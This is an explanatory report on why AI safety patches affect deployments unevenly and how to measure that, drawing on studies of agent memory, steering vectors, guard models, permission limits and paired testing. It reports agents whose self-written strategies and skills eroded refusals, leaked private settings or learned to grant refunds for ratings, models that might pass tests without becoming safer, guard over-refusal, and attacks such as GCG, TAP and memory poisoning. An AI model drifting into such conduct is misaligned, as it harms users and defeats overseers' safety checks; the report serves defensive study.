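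A better model can't recover notes that its predecessor deleted. In another example, GPT-4o-mini deleted 86 of its notes in a single edit after session 24 and kept five. If GPT-6 Luna had taken over at session 30, it could have protected only the notes that were left. The benefit of an update can therefore depend on how long a deployment ran before receiving it.

Agents that make the same mistake may also need different updates. In one test, six of seven memory systems named the wrong bank when asked which service the user's budget app worked with. Three of them answered correctly when the model was given the right items from its own memory. The other three had lost the bank's name or its connection to the app, and answered correctly only when given the original conversation. An update to the search software could therefore help only the first three.

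AgingBench measures whether facts survive, not whether the agent is safe. Forgetting an allergy or a spending limit could cause harm, but forgetting could also remove the kind of outdated private detail that makes violations more common as memory grows. Zhu and colleagues changed only the model that writes the memory, while an ordinary update usually changes the model that reads it too.

### Reading another model's notes

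*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* tests the reading side, with 48 invented histories and two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered questions from its own memory and from the other's:

| Reader | Own notes | Other model's notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.9 points |
| Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.3 points |

Averaging the results from both directions would make switching the note writer look nearly harmless. The main cause of the effect seems to be evidence the writer left out. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's kept 64.5%. When both models filled in records with fixed fields instead of free-form notes, switching the writer changed accuracy by at most about 0.1 points. However, the researchers had designed those fields to fit the test, and real conversations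 are less predictable.

When the models tried to repair the old notes using only the notes themselves, neither reached 90% of the accuracy it got from its own fresh notes in any of the 48 histories. With the original conversations, Qwen reached that target in 34 histories, but Llama reached it in none because it ran out of output space every time. A company that deletes old conversations to protect its customers' privacy may also lose its best chance of repairing the agent's notes after an update.

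The search software can also reduce the gain from an update. Updating the embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for the search, raised accuracy by 11.9 points when all the stored text was converted again, but by only 5.0 points when half of it was. The software gave no error message because the old and new lists had the same length.

Some experimental agents store memory as learned numbers and update them with a trained rule. *RPMem* (2026) changed the model halfway through a user's history but kept the old rule. After a switch from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to an 8-billion-parameter one, accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 91.4% using a rule trained for the larger model. After a switch from the larger model to the smaller, accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 86.0% using a rule trained for the smaller model.

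### Agents that change their own behavior

Besides saving facts, some agents write strategies, build tools or rearrange the steps they follow, and a few train their own weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) calls it "misevolution" when such changes lead to unintended harmful behavior.

In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and saved what it had learned as strategies. It refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before the experiment, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

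An agent's behavior can change suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, a service agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped. This was one run with ten test questions at each check, but it shows how two agents with the same model could behave differently after a single conversation.

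Saved tools are a more lasting problem. Shao's team gave eight models a harmless task they might build a tool for, then a similar task with a security risk. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Depending on the model, the tool was vulnerable in 24% to 48% of cases. A later update could teach the model to write safer code, but it would not change the code the agent had already saved.

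*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of saved procedures, which it calls skills. In its example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends local settings files to a team server and to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends private settings to an outside address.

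The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for writing skills. Each series of tasks had nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. After each task, the researchers deleted everything except the skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the danger came from the earlier malicious requests rather than from saving skills.

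All of Mao's agents used the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. With one skill-writing method, the harm rate in the new session was still 14.7% on OpenClaw (11 of 75 tasks) and 29.3% on Codex (22 of 75). This suggests that the surrounding software matters, though the gap is only slightly larger than chance might produce.

*SEABench* compared agents that had modified themselves with agents that had not. The modified agents failed on safety in 32% of attempts (1,105 of 3,435), compared with 24% (833) for the unmodified ones. The researchers had searched for sequences of tasks likely to cause trouble, so these figures do not estimate the risk in ordinary use.

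### Does a later safety update remove what the agent learned?

In experiments so far, telling an agent to treat its saved strategies as references and not as rules has only partly restored its safety. When Shao and colleagues gave the coding agent this instruction, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 12.5 of the 45 points it had lost. Attack success fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%.

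The result for a changed workflow was similar. After an agent rearranged its steps to do better on coding problems, its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow produced three answers and combined them. In one case the researchers examined, the combining step selected a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. Adding a safety instruction to that step raised the refusal rate to only 13.1%.

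A provider that tests such a fix only on a new coding agent could easily miss how much it matters. A new agent already refuses 99.4% of harmful requests, so the test would show almost no benefit. It also could not show that a changed agent still refused only two-thirds of harmful requests after the fix.

Deleting the strategies would be more thorough and should restore the model's refusals, since the 99.4% figure comes from the same model without them. But the customer would lose everything useful the agent had learned.

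Mao's team tried to avoid this choice by checking each skill when the agent writes it and again when the agent retrieves it. On OpenClaw, the checks cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but completion of harmless tasks there also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version reduced harm to 5.3% and kept completion at 52.0%. Both versions ran from the beginning, so the results show that checks can keep unsafe skills from spreading, but not that a check added later would clean up an existing collection.

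### Weights that keep changing in use

The hardest case for an update is a deployment that trains its own weights as it works. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety testing depends on the developer freezing the model, so that testers and users get the same weights. If a coding assistant instead learns from every accepted or rejected suggestion, its weights soon differ from the ones that were tested.

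The article gives an example of how this could make a model less safe even if no one attacks it. Users sometimes object when a model refuses, and many of them have good reasons. A model that learns from user satisfaction may become more likely to give in, and over thousands of conversations it could begin to accept requests it would once have refused.

Shao's experiments offer some support. Two small Qwen models became less safe over 200 steps of training themselves on coding tasks they had invented. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, additional safety training raised the rate of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its original level.

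A provider that wants to patch such a fleet has two poor options. At time t, deployment i has the weights θ₀ + uᵢ(t), where θ₀ is the base model and uᵢ(t) is everything the deployment has learned since it started. Replacing these weights with a patched base model, θ₀ + s, erases both useful and harmful learning. Adding the patch s to the current weights gives θ₀ + uᵢ(t) + s, which keeps the harmful changes along with the useful ones. Unlike an ordinary fine-tune, the deployment also keeps changing after the patch arrives, so it could gradually unlearn the patch.

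The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts this with a harmful document in an agent's memory. The operator can delete the document, but nobody knows how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights reliably. A model with a single weight shows why. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and each conversation moves it halfway toward some target:

| | After conversation 1 (harmful, target 8) | After conversation 2 (harmless, target 4) |
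|---|---|---|
| With the harmful conversation | 4 | 4 |
| Without it | 0 | 2 |

The harmful conversation added 4 to the weight. Subtracting 4 at the end gives 0, but without that conversation the weight would have been 2. Subtraction gives the wrong answer because the second step depended on the weight after the first. A developer could instead restore the weights from before the harmful conversation and repeat all the later training, much as Yao's team replays an agent's session. That requires saved weights and a complete record of what each deployment learned from.

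Deleting a document often leaves behind summaries and plans that came from it, so the contrast is less sharp than the article suggests. But an operator can at least read those and search for the source. When the same information is in both an agent's notes and its weights, the operator has to remove it from both. Otherwise the model can regenerate the deleted content and put it back into memory, which *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) calls backflow.

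In January 2026, the Oxford article said that this kind of learning was not yet happening at scale in frontier models. It proposes limits on how much a deployed model may differ from the tested version, and detailed logs of what the model has learned. Testing more often would help only if the tests stay out of the training data, because a model that learns from its tests might learn to pass them without becoming safer.

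## Which interventions work most evenly across deployments?

A safety update works differently across deployments because its effect depends on each one's fine-tunes, memories and learned habits. An intervention that doesn't depend on these should work more evenly. For example, a spending limit below £2,000 in a company's payment software stops its agent from sending that amount, whatever the agent has in its notes.

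An intervention can have uneven effects and still leave deployments equally safe. Suppose unsafe payments make up 10% of one agent's actions and 2% of another's, and the limit blocks them all. The rate falls by 10 percentage points for the first agent and 2 for the second, but both end at zero. Wang's adapter likewise had uneven effects on four fine-tunes but left them almost equally safe. A deployment's final level of safety usually matters more than the size of the change.

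| Intervention | What can make the results uneven | What it asks of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the base and rebuild each fine-tune | The customer's data and training method | The original training data, computing time and a new round of tests |
| Add a system-prompt instruction | Other text in the context, the fine-tune and the kind of request | Little, unless it conflicts with the product's own instructions |
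| Steer the activations | Changes that fine-tuning made inside the model | Access to the activations, and often separate settings |
| Correct a memory | Copies of the bad note, and searches that miss the correction | A search through everything the agent has saved |
| Filter requests or actions from outside | The mix of requests, and any customer data the filter reads | Delay, and some harmless requests refused |
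| Limit permissions | Routes to the same action that the limit doesn't cover | More approvals and less automation |

### Rebuilt fine-tunes and new instructions

Rebuilding a customer's fine-tune on the new base model removes the mismatch between the two. But the customer's training can weaken the new safety training just as it weakened the old. Rebuilding is also expensive, and a customer that no longer has its training data can't do it.

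How a customer fine-tunes a model can matter as much as the base model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained copies of the same base models to refuse harmful requests in three ways. One copy of each imitated example answers, another imitated answers that included reasoning, and the third learned to prefer good answers to bad ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT was 34.3% for the first copy, 6.7% for the second and 1.2% for the third. In the same order, the copies refused 59.6%, 42.8% and 34.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The third copy was trained on a different mix of examples, so the method may not explain all of its lead. These were safety fine-tunes rather than ordinary customer ones, but the results make it doubtful that sharing a base model is enough to make deployments behave alike.

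A new instruction is much cheaper, and a provider can send it to all its deployments in minutes. Its effect depends on what else is in the context and on what people ask. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Self-Reminder, which adds a reminder to answer responsibly, in *MEMBRANE*, using Qwen3-8B and 320 harmful requests disguised in six ways. Attack success fell by 36 to 53 points for the four disguises that rely on persuasion or repeated rewording. It rose by about 5 points for the other two, which hide the request inside another task or scramble its characters.

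The small rises may not be real, because the researchers scored the unprotected model differently. Still, a customer whose attackers scramble their text would get far less than the 50-point improvement that another customer might see. Both would also see more over-refusal, since the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1–2% to 16–20%.

### Can one steering vector serve a whole fleet?

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The software adds a fixed vector v, at strength α, to the activations h of a layer:

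h′ = h + αv

A provider could compute one steering vector on its base model and send it to every deployment without any training, but early results were discouraging. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that for many of its datasets, a vector shifted the model's behavior the wrong way on almost half of the inputs.

Later work partly explained why. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors from seven types of prompts. All seven types worked on average, but the effect varied widely and was often the opposite of the intended one. Researchers compute a vector from the differences in activations between paired examples with and without the target behavior. Steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions across pairs. *Understanding Unreliability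 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also found that variation in their direction matters more than variation in their size. A provider can measure how closely the directions agree before releasing a vector, although the measurement would be on its own model.

Where a steering vector is applied can matter more than which dataset it was trained on. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models to acknowledge cues from the prompt in their written reasoning. Vectors from every training dataset had a positive effect on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, but the effect was about zero on the smallest model, Gemma-3 4B.

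Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, came closest to testing a fleet. They trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and moved them between relatives of the same model. This table shows how well the base model's vectors worked in its relatives, as a share of the gain that each relative got from vectors of its own:

| Model that received the base model's vectors | Share of the gain |
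|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74% |

Each share is relative to the gain that model could reach, which differed between models, so the shares don't measure effects in points. But the choice of scale can't explain a change of sign. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse at math, by about a third of what the Instruct model's own vectors would have added. This is direct evidence that the same intervention can help one model and harm a related one, although it was tested on math, not safety.

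A vector carries over from one model to another only if each of its positions has the same meaning in both. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) reports that 96.2% to 100% of positions carried over between models descended from one base, including instruction-tuned and math versions of Qwen2.5. Mismatched positions are therefore probably not the problem within one fleet, though the layers that process the vector may respond to it differently. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, which were trained separately, only a small share of positions could be matched reliably. Position 17 in one model could correspond to position 203 in the other, with its sign reversed. A provider that moves to a newly pretrained base should therefore expect to recompute its vectors.

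Fine-tuning can also move the layer where a vector works best. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, looked for the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B-chat and in a medical fine-tune of it, and found the two directions most clearly at different layers. They then wrote a direction into the fine-tune's weights and measured how often an automated attack called GCG succeeded:

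| Direction | Layer | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31% |
| Base model's | Base model's | 20% |
| Base model's | Fine-tune's | 4% |
| Fine-tune's own | Fine-tune's | 25% |

A provider that sent out the right direction but with the base model's layer number would have achieved only 11 of the 27 points of improvement.

### The side effects of steering

Steering can affect deployments evenly and still be a bad intervention. Chhabra's team applied plain steering toward refusal to five fine-tunes, three of Llama 2 and two of Gemma 2, and gave them 1,000 ordinary instructions. Refusal rates rose by 88.9 to 98.5 percentage points, which made all five models useless.

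This can happen because plain steering adds the same amount to every request. Chhabra and colleagues' own method, SPECTRA, uses a formula much like Han and Takahashi's patch, with one addition:

W′ = W + αr(rᵀΠW)

Here r is the base model's refusal direction, and Π keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful requests. If a harmful request gives a signal of 10 in that part and a harmless one gives 0.5, the patch at α = 0.2 adds 2 to the first and 0.1 to the second. Plain steering at a strength of 2 would add 2 to both. With SPECTRA, refusals of the ordinary instructions changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points.

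Its safety effects were less even. The success rate of an attack called TAP fell from 22%, 58% and 28% against the medical, legal and financial Llama fine-tunes to 0% against all three. Against the same models, the success rate of a second attack, GCG, fell from 31% to 6%, from 66% to 43% and from 62% to 47%. Chhabra's team had also chosen the layer, the strength and the size of the protected part separately for each fine-tune. A provider with thousands of customers would have to automate that tuning and would be releasing a family of related patches instead of one.

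Nguyen and colleagues also found differences between copies of one base model. Steering toward refusal cut attack success by 18.8 points in the Gemma copy that had learned from reasoning and by 8 points in the one that had only imitated answers. With 250 test requests, chance could just account for that gap, if the answers before and after steering vary independently. Steering more clearly damaged the Llama copies, whose scores on a general knowledge test fell by 7 to 19 points at a strength of 5. At a strength of 10, none scored above 4%, far worse than guessing. Steering barely changed the Gemma copies' scores.

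Customers may use their own steering vectors, for example to set a tone, and these can accidentally weaken refusals. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that removing the refusal direction from such a vector helped only a little. Using a more careful search to find and remove the harmful component restored refusals in three models and kept most of the vector's intended effect. A provider can't make this correction if it doesn't know about the customer's vector.

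### Writing to a guard's memory or retraining it

A guard is a separate model that checks requests before the main model receives them. When a new kind of attack appears, the provider can retrain the guard or, with a system like MEMBRANE, add an entry to the system's memory. Each entry describes a kind of request the guard should block and similar requests it should allow. For example, an entry might describe requests that use a fictional story to get working details about weapons, along with acceptable requests such as brainstorming safety protocols. For each request, the system searches for related entries, discards those that don't apply and gives the rest to the guard.

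A new entry can change the decision only for requests that retrieve it. Retraining changes the weights the guard uses for every request. Choi and colleagues compared the two on harmless requests that look dangerous, from a test called OR-Bench-Hard:

| Version of the guard | Qwen3-8B | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56.9% refused | 18.7% refused |
| With MEMBRANE's memory | 33.5% | – |
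| Retrained on the kind of attack it would face | 65.0% | 30.4% |
| Retrained on other kinds of attack | 94.1% | 85.1% |

After retraining on a small set of attacks, the guards treated anything that resembled one as dangerous. This would harm some deployments much more than others. A children's homework helper might receive few such requests, while a security company could have most of its legitimate requests blocked.

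Retraining stopped more attacks than the memory version did, but it also led to more refusals of harmless requests. In tests of the Qwen guard on a kind of attack missing from its training, the retrained version let through 0.9% of the harmful requests on average, compared with 12.7% for the memory version, even after the memory version learned from the attacks as they arrived. The retrained version refused 17.5% to 20.4% of the matching harmless requests, compared with 3.6% to 5.4% for the memory version. A provider facing an urgent threat might reasonably accept the stricter guard for a while.

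MEMBRANE has its own drawbacks. It takes about 13 seconds per request, or 2.3 without the step that discards irrelevant entries. As it learned from live attacks, it refused more harmless requests in 11 of 12 tests. On agent tasks, it refused 7% to 14% of harmless requests when it ran on Qwen3-8B and 11% to 48% on four other models, so a design that suits one customer can refuse too many harmless requests for another.

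A guard that keeps learning can also make deployments behave more differently from one another. In one test on agent tasks, a stream of persuasion attacks cut the share of harmful tasks the guard admitted from 73.9% to 34.5%, but raised its refusals of harmless tasks from 5.1% to 17.0%. One shared memory would keep customers' guards alike, but if each guard learns only from its own customer's traffic, a guard that has never faced persuasion attacks won't change in either way.

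The same guard can protect some deployments better than others if it reads data that differs between them. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) presents a guard that decides whether an agent may carry out an action. A version trained without memory examples was right in 90.2% of cases without user memory but only 74.3% of cases with it. The two sets contain different cases, so memory may not account for the whole gap. But a provider that tested such a guard only on new agents would overestimate how well it works on agents with long histories. The monitor that checks retrieved notes before the model answers has the same weakness, because its accuracy depends on what the notes contain.

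A filter that reads only the current request avoids this problem but misses anything that depends on history, like the saved skill in Mao's example that leaked private settings.

### Limits on what an agent can do

For actions such as payments, deletions and outgoing messages, permission limits should work most evenly of all the interventions here, as long as they cover every route to the action. A permission limit acts after all the model's processing, so the check doesn't depend on the agent's fine-tune, instructions or memory. Payment software, for example, only compares the amount with a set limit.

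Let c be the share of a deployment's unsafe actions that go through the controlled route. If the limit blocks all of those and nothing else changes, the rate of unsafe actions falls from p to

(1 − c)p

For example, two agents might both start with an unsafe payment rate of 10%. One can pay only through the company's payment software, so c = 1 and its rate falls to zero. The other makes 40% of its unsafe payments through the bank's website, so its rate falls only to 4%. Its rate may stay higher than that if it tries the website whenever the software blocks a payment. An agent could also split a £2,000 payment into four installments of £500, so the software needs a limit on the daily total as well as on each payment.

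The inconvenience varies more between customers than the protection does. If 2% of a café's invoices are above £500, its owner rarely has to approve one. A building firm with 60% of its invoices above that amount would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. The provider can let customers set their own limits, but then some will set them too high.

Permission limits also do little to prevent harmful answers. They can't stop the pharmacy's assistant from giving bad advice about sleeping tablets, so a provider still depends on the model, its instructions and filters to keep answers safe.

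### Making deployments more alike

A provider can reduce the differences between deployments instead of looking for an update that suits them all. One option is a shared memory design, in which every deployment uses the same software to write, store and search notes. The AgingBench results suggest that this would remove one source of uneven effects, but the notes themselves would still differ. Customers would also have to convert their existing notes, might lose some of them, and would give up memory designs that suit their work.

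Periodic resets also limit those differences. If every deployment clears its memory once a month, no agent has more than a month of notes, and the provider can schedule updates for the day of the reset. But users then have to repeat their preferences and corrections, and an agent may lose track of unfinished work. A narrower reset would delete only the strategies and procedures that the agent wrote. For Shao's coding agent, this should restore the lost refusals, but it would also delete any useful methods the agent had saved.

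The provider could standardize the training method for fine-tunes along with the base model. Nguyen's results suggest that this would help, but customers could no longer choose the method that works best on their task. A patch like TRACE, which is trained across simulated fine-tunes, might spare customers some of the rebuilding.

Enforcing rules outside the model leaves customers free to adapt everything inside it, but it delays their requests and blocks some of their work. A delay of thirteen seconds per request hardly matters for a report that runs overnight, but it would ruin a live chat.

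### Can a uniform fleet fail all at once?

Standardization creates a risk that one attack will break every deployment at once. Suppose a new attack has a 5% chance of working on each of 100 deployments. If the deployments fail independently, about five will fail, and the chance of more than 15 failing is less than one in a thousand. If they are identical, there is a 95% chance that none fails and a 5% chance that all 100 do. The expected number of failures is five in both cases, but a provider can handle five broken deployments much more easily than 100.

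If customers share a guard memory, an attacker would need to break into only one memory to affect all of them. In one of Choi's tests, an attacker with direct access to the memory added false entries at a rate of 20%. The entries described harmless requests as dangerous, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 32.1%. Refusals fell back to 10.8% when the system gave little weight to entries that nobody had vetted.

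However, today's differences between deployments don't offer much protection against such failures. Customers didn't choose those differences to make the fleet robust, and all the copies share a base model. GCG succeeded against all three of Chhabra's unpatched Llama fine-tunes, in 31% to 66% of attempts. Diversity helps only if the copies fail on different requests, and fine-tunes that have all lost some of the same safety training may well fail on the same ones.

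Deliberately combining different kinds of protection is more promising. If a filter and a permission limit each miss 5% of unsafe actions, and their misses are independent, only 0.25% get past both. If they miss the same actions, 5% get past. Two filters built on the same model would probably share many blind spots, while a language model and a fixed spending limit have little in common. Choi and colleagues likewise recommend MEMBRANE as one layer among several, alongside safety training, access control and monitoring.

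## How can uneven effects be measured?

To choose between interventions, a provider has to measure what each one does in individual deployments, because a fleet average can hide serious harm. Suppose every deployment in a fleet gives unsafe outputs on 5% of risky requests, and the provider releases a patch:

| Share of deployments | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1% | −4 points |
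| 10% | 5% | 11% | +6 points |
| Whole fleet | 5% | 2% | −3 points |

The fleet's rate has fallen by three-fifths, but a tenth of the customers now get more than twice as many unsafe outputs as before. Their deployments produce 55% of the remaining unsafe outputs. If these customers send only 2% of the requests, the rate across all traffic is 1.2%, which looks even better. Collecting more traffic would only make the provider more certain that the patch had worked.

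### The same requests before and after

The tester therefore needs to measure the patch's effect separately for each deployment. In a paired design, the tester sends the same test requests to a deployment before and after the patch, then compares the results request by request. Some requests are more likely than others to draw an unsafe answer from either version, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" gain in precision.

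For example, 1,000 requests might produce 60 unsafe outputs before a patch and 40 after it. From these totals alone, the 95% margin on the 2-point improvement is 1.9 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. Now suppose the paired results show that 30 requests drew unsafe outputs both times, 30 only before the patch and 10 only after it. Each request has a difference d of −1, 0 or +1, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of the average difference over n requests as

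SE = √(Var(d) / n)

The margin shrinks to 1.2 points. Without pairing, the tester would need about 2,400 requests on each side to do as well.

Repeated runs help too, but only up to a point. With n requests and k runs of each, the variance of the measured effect is roughly

σ²(between requests) / n + σ²(within requests) / nk

Repeating the same requests shrinks only the second term, so a tester learns less from running 100 requests ten times than from running 1,000 different requests once. The first term matters if the tester wants to generalize to similar requests outside the test. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population they represent, and the margin of error is larger for the wider population.

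The test also has to use each deployment's own settings. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then tested whether the model would turn down resources and access it didn't need. With reasoning on, it gave the acceptable answer 1.2 points less often than a copy trained only on correct advice, a difference that could be due to chance. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. Although this was a harmful fine-tune, not a safety patch, it shows that one change to the weights can have very different effects on two deployments that differ in a single setting.

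### An unchanged control group

Other things can change between the two tests. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. A control group of deployments that don't get the patch shows how much the results move on their own. If c stands for the control group, the effect on deployment i is

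effectᵢ = [pᵢ(after) − pᵢ(before)] − [p_c(after) − p_c(before)]

If a patched deployment's rate falls from 10% to 7% and the control group's falls from 10% to 8%, the patch's estimated effect is only one percentage point. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) describes it as arguably the most popular design for studies without a true experiment.

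The subtraction removes the effect of anything that moves both groups by the same number of points, such as a server fault or a stricter judge model. It doesn't remove the effect of a change in only one group, such as months of new memories gained only by the patched deployments.

Economists usually have to find a comparable group, but a software tester can make one by copying a deployment with all its notes and settings and patching only one copy. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) uses a similar design to study messages between agents. Each condition starts from the same frozen state, and one delivers a neutral message in the same format as the real one. A tester could likewise compare a patch that adds an instruction with a neutral instruction of equal length. If both had the same effect, the effect would not be due to the patch's content.

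A control group adds its own noise, and if it is as small as the patched group, the variance of the estimated effect roughly doubles. The control matters most for the claim that the patch harmed deployment C. It matters less for the claim that the patch affected A and C differently, because a shift common to all deployments cancels when the tester subtracts one patched deployment's effect from the other's.

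For claims about a type of deployment, such as medical assistants, the number of deployments matters more than the number of answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared how four Chinese and four American models treated political requests and other harmful ones. It found a difference-in-differences of 18.4 points from 924 answers. But there are only 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of those divisions gave a result at least as large. Without the two most permissive American models, the difference was −0.9 points.

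### Changes that cancel out

Even within one deployment, a net effect of zero can hide many changes. Take 1,000 requests with these results:

| | Safe after | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe before | 920 | 30 |
| Unsafe before | 30 | 20 |

The unsafe rate is 5% both before and after the update. The regression rate, the share of previously acceptable outputs that are no longer acceptable, is 30 out of 950, or 3.2%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls this the negative flip rate when the outputs are right or wrong answers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all requests instead, which would give 3.0% here, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

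Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a broader drift statistic, the probability that two versions give different outcomes on one request:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g(x) is the type of outcome for request x, such as an answer, a refusal, a handover to a person or permission for an action. If "safe" in the table means that the model declined and "unsafe" means that it answered, D is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. Drift can be good or bad, so D only identifies requests to inspect. It also misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If the pharmacy's assistant used to recommend one tablet and now recommends two, both outcomes are answers and D does not change.

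Both measures also reflect random variation between runs. If every request had a 5% chance of an unsafe output on each run, two runs of an unchanged deployment would disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of requests, a larger share than in the table. The tester should therefore run the unpatched version twice and measure how much more the patched version differs from it than the two unpatched runs differ from each other.

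In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran 2,000 exam questions ten times on each version of two small open-weight models. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised accuracy by 1.6 points. By the paper's measure, the newer version did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. These shares are probably too high, because a change of two answers in ten was enough to count. A model that gets a question right half the time would show that much change by luck about half the time. But the median change among the counted questions was five answers in ten. Luck would produce a change that large at most about 4% of the time, so much of the change must be real.

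The losses were concentrated in some subjects. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, psychology and economics, so a physics tutor built on it could have got worse while a legal assistant improved. At temperature zero, single runs missed 42% of the questions that Cacioli counted as changed, so running each question once would have been a poor way to measure these changes.

An ordinary A/B test gives each user only one of two versions, so the tester can't see which cases regress. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that such a test can only put limits on the share of cases in which the new version does worse. In the fleet whose unsafe rate fell from 5% to 2%, anywhere from 0% to 2% of requests could have gone from safe to unsafe. If the tester also knows each deployment's rates, the lower limit rises to 0.6%. Running both versions on copies of a deployment avoids much of this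 problem, because the tester sees both results for each request. The tester can replay real conversations to supply the requests.

### How many deployments, and how many runs?

If a harmed group makes up a share g of the fleet, a random sample of m deployments misses it completely with probability (1 − g)ᵐ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one member, the tester needs

m = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − g)

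This gives 29 deployments for a group that is 10% of the fleet and 299 for a group that is 1%.

A test can include a harmed deployment and still miss the harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 11% in one deployment, the tester needs about 320 independent requests before the patch and 320 after it. Each randomly chosen deployment in the example then has an 8% chance of being both harmed and detected. With 29 deployments, the tester has about a 91% chance of detecting harm in at least one, and raising that chance to 95% takes 36 deployments.

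Rare failures take far more runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the "rule of three":

p ≈ 3 / n

A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Testing 200 deployments separately to that standard takes about 6 million runs.

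The tester could instead spread 30,000 runs over all 200 deployments. If none fails, the average failure rate across them is probably below 1 in 10,000. But each deployment has had only 150 runs, so its own rate could still be as high as 2%.

A report of "no change" needs to include how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan does this for each comparison. With 35 harmful requests, each run twice, the smallest shift he could reliably detect was between 11 and 23 points, depending on the comparison. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many requests.

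### Sharing information between deployments

Testing every deployment separately is expensive, and treating them all as one hides their differences. Hierarchical models are a compromise. They estimate each deployment's effect from its own results and from the rest of the fleet. In a simple version, if yᵢ is the effect measured in deployment i and μ is the fleet's average effect, the estimate is

wyᵢ + (1 − w)μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + sᵢ²)

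Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across the fleet, and sᵢ is the standard error of yᵢ. A deployment with few runs has a large sᵢ, so the model pulls that deployment's estimate strongly toward the average. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends such models for expensive tests with fewer than 20 data points each.

In the example fleet, μ is −3 points and τ is 3 points. Suppose the tester sends 100 requests before and after the patch, and each deployment's measured effect happens to equal its true one:

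| True effect | Requests on each side | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −4 points | 100 | −3.6 points |
| +6 points | 100 | +0.4 points |
| +6 points | 2,000 | +5.3 points |

The estimate for the typical deployment is close to the truth, but with 100 requests, a deployment whose unsafe rate has more than doubled appears almost unchanged. The statistical model assumes that effects cluster around one average, but the effects in this fleet form two distinct groups. Pulling each deployment's estimate toward the average of similar deployments would help if the tester knew what the harmed deployments had in common.

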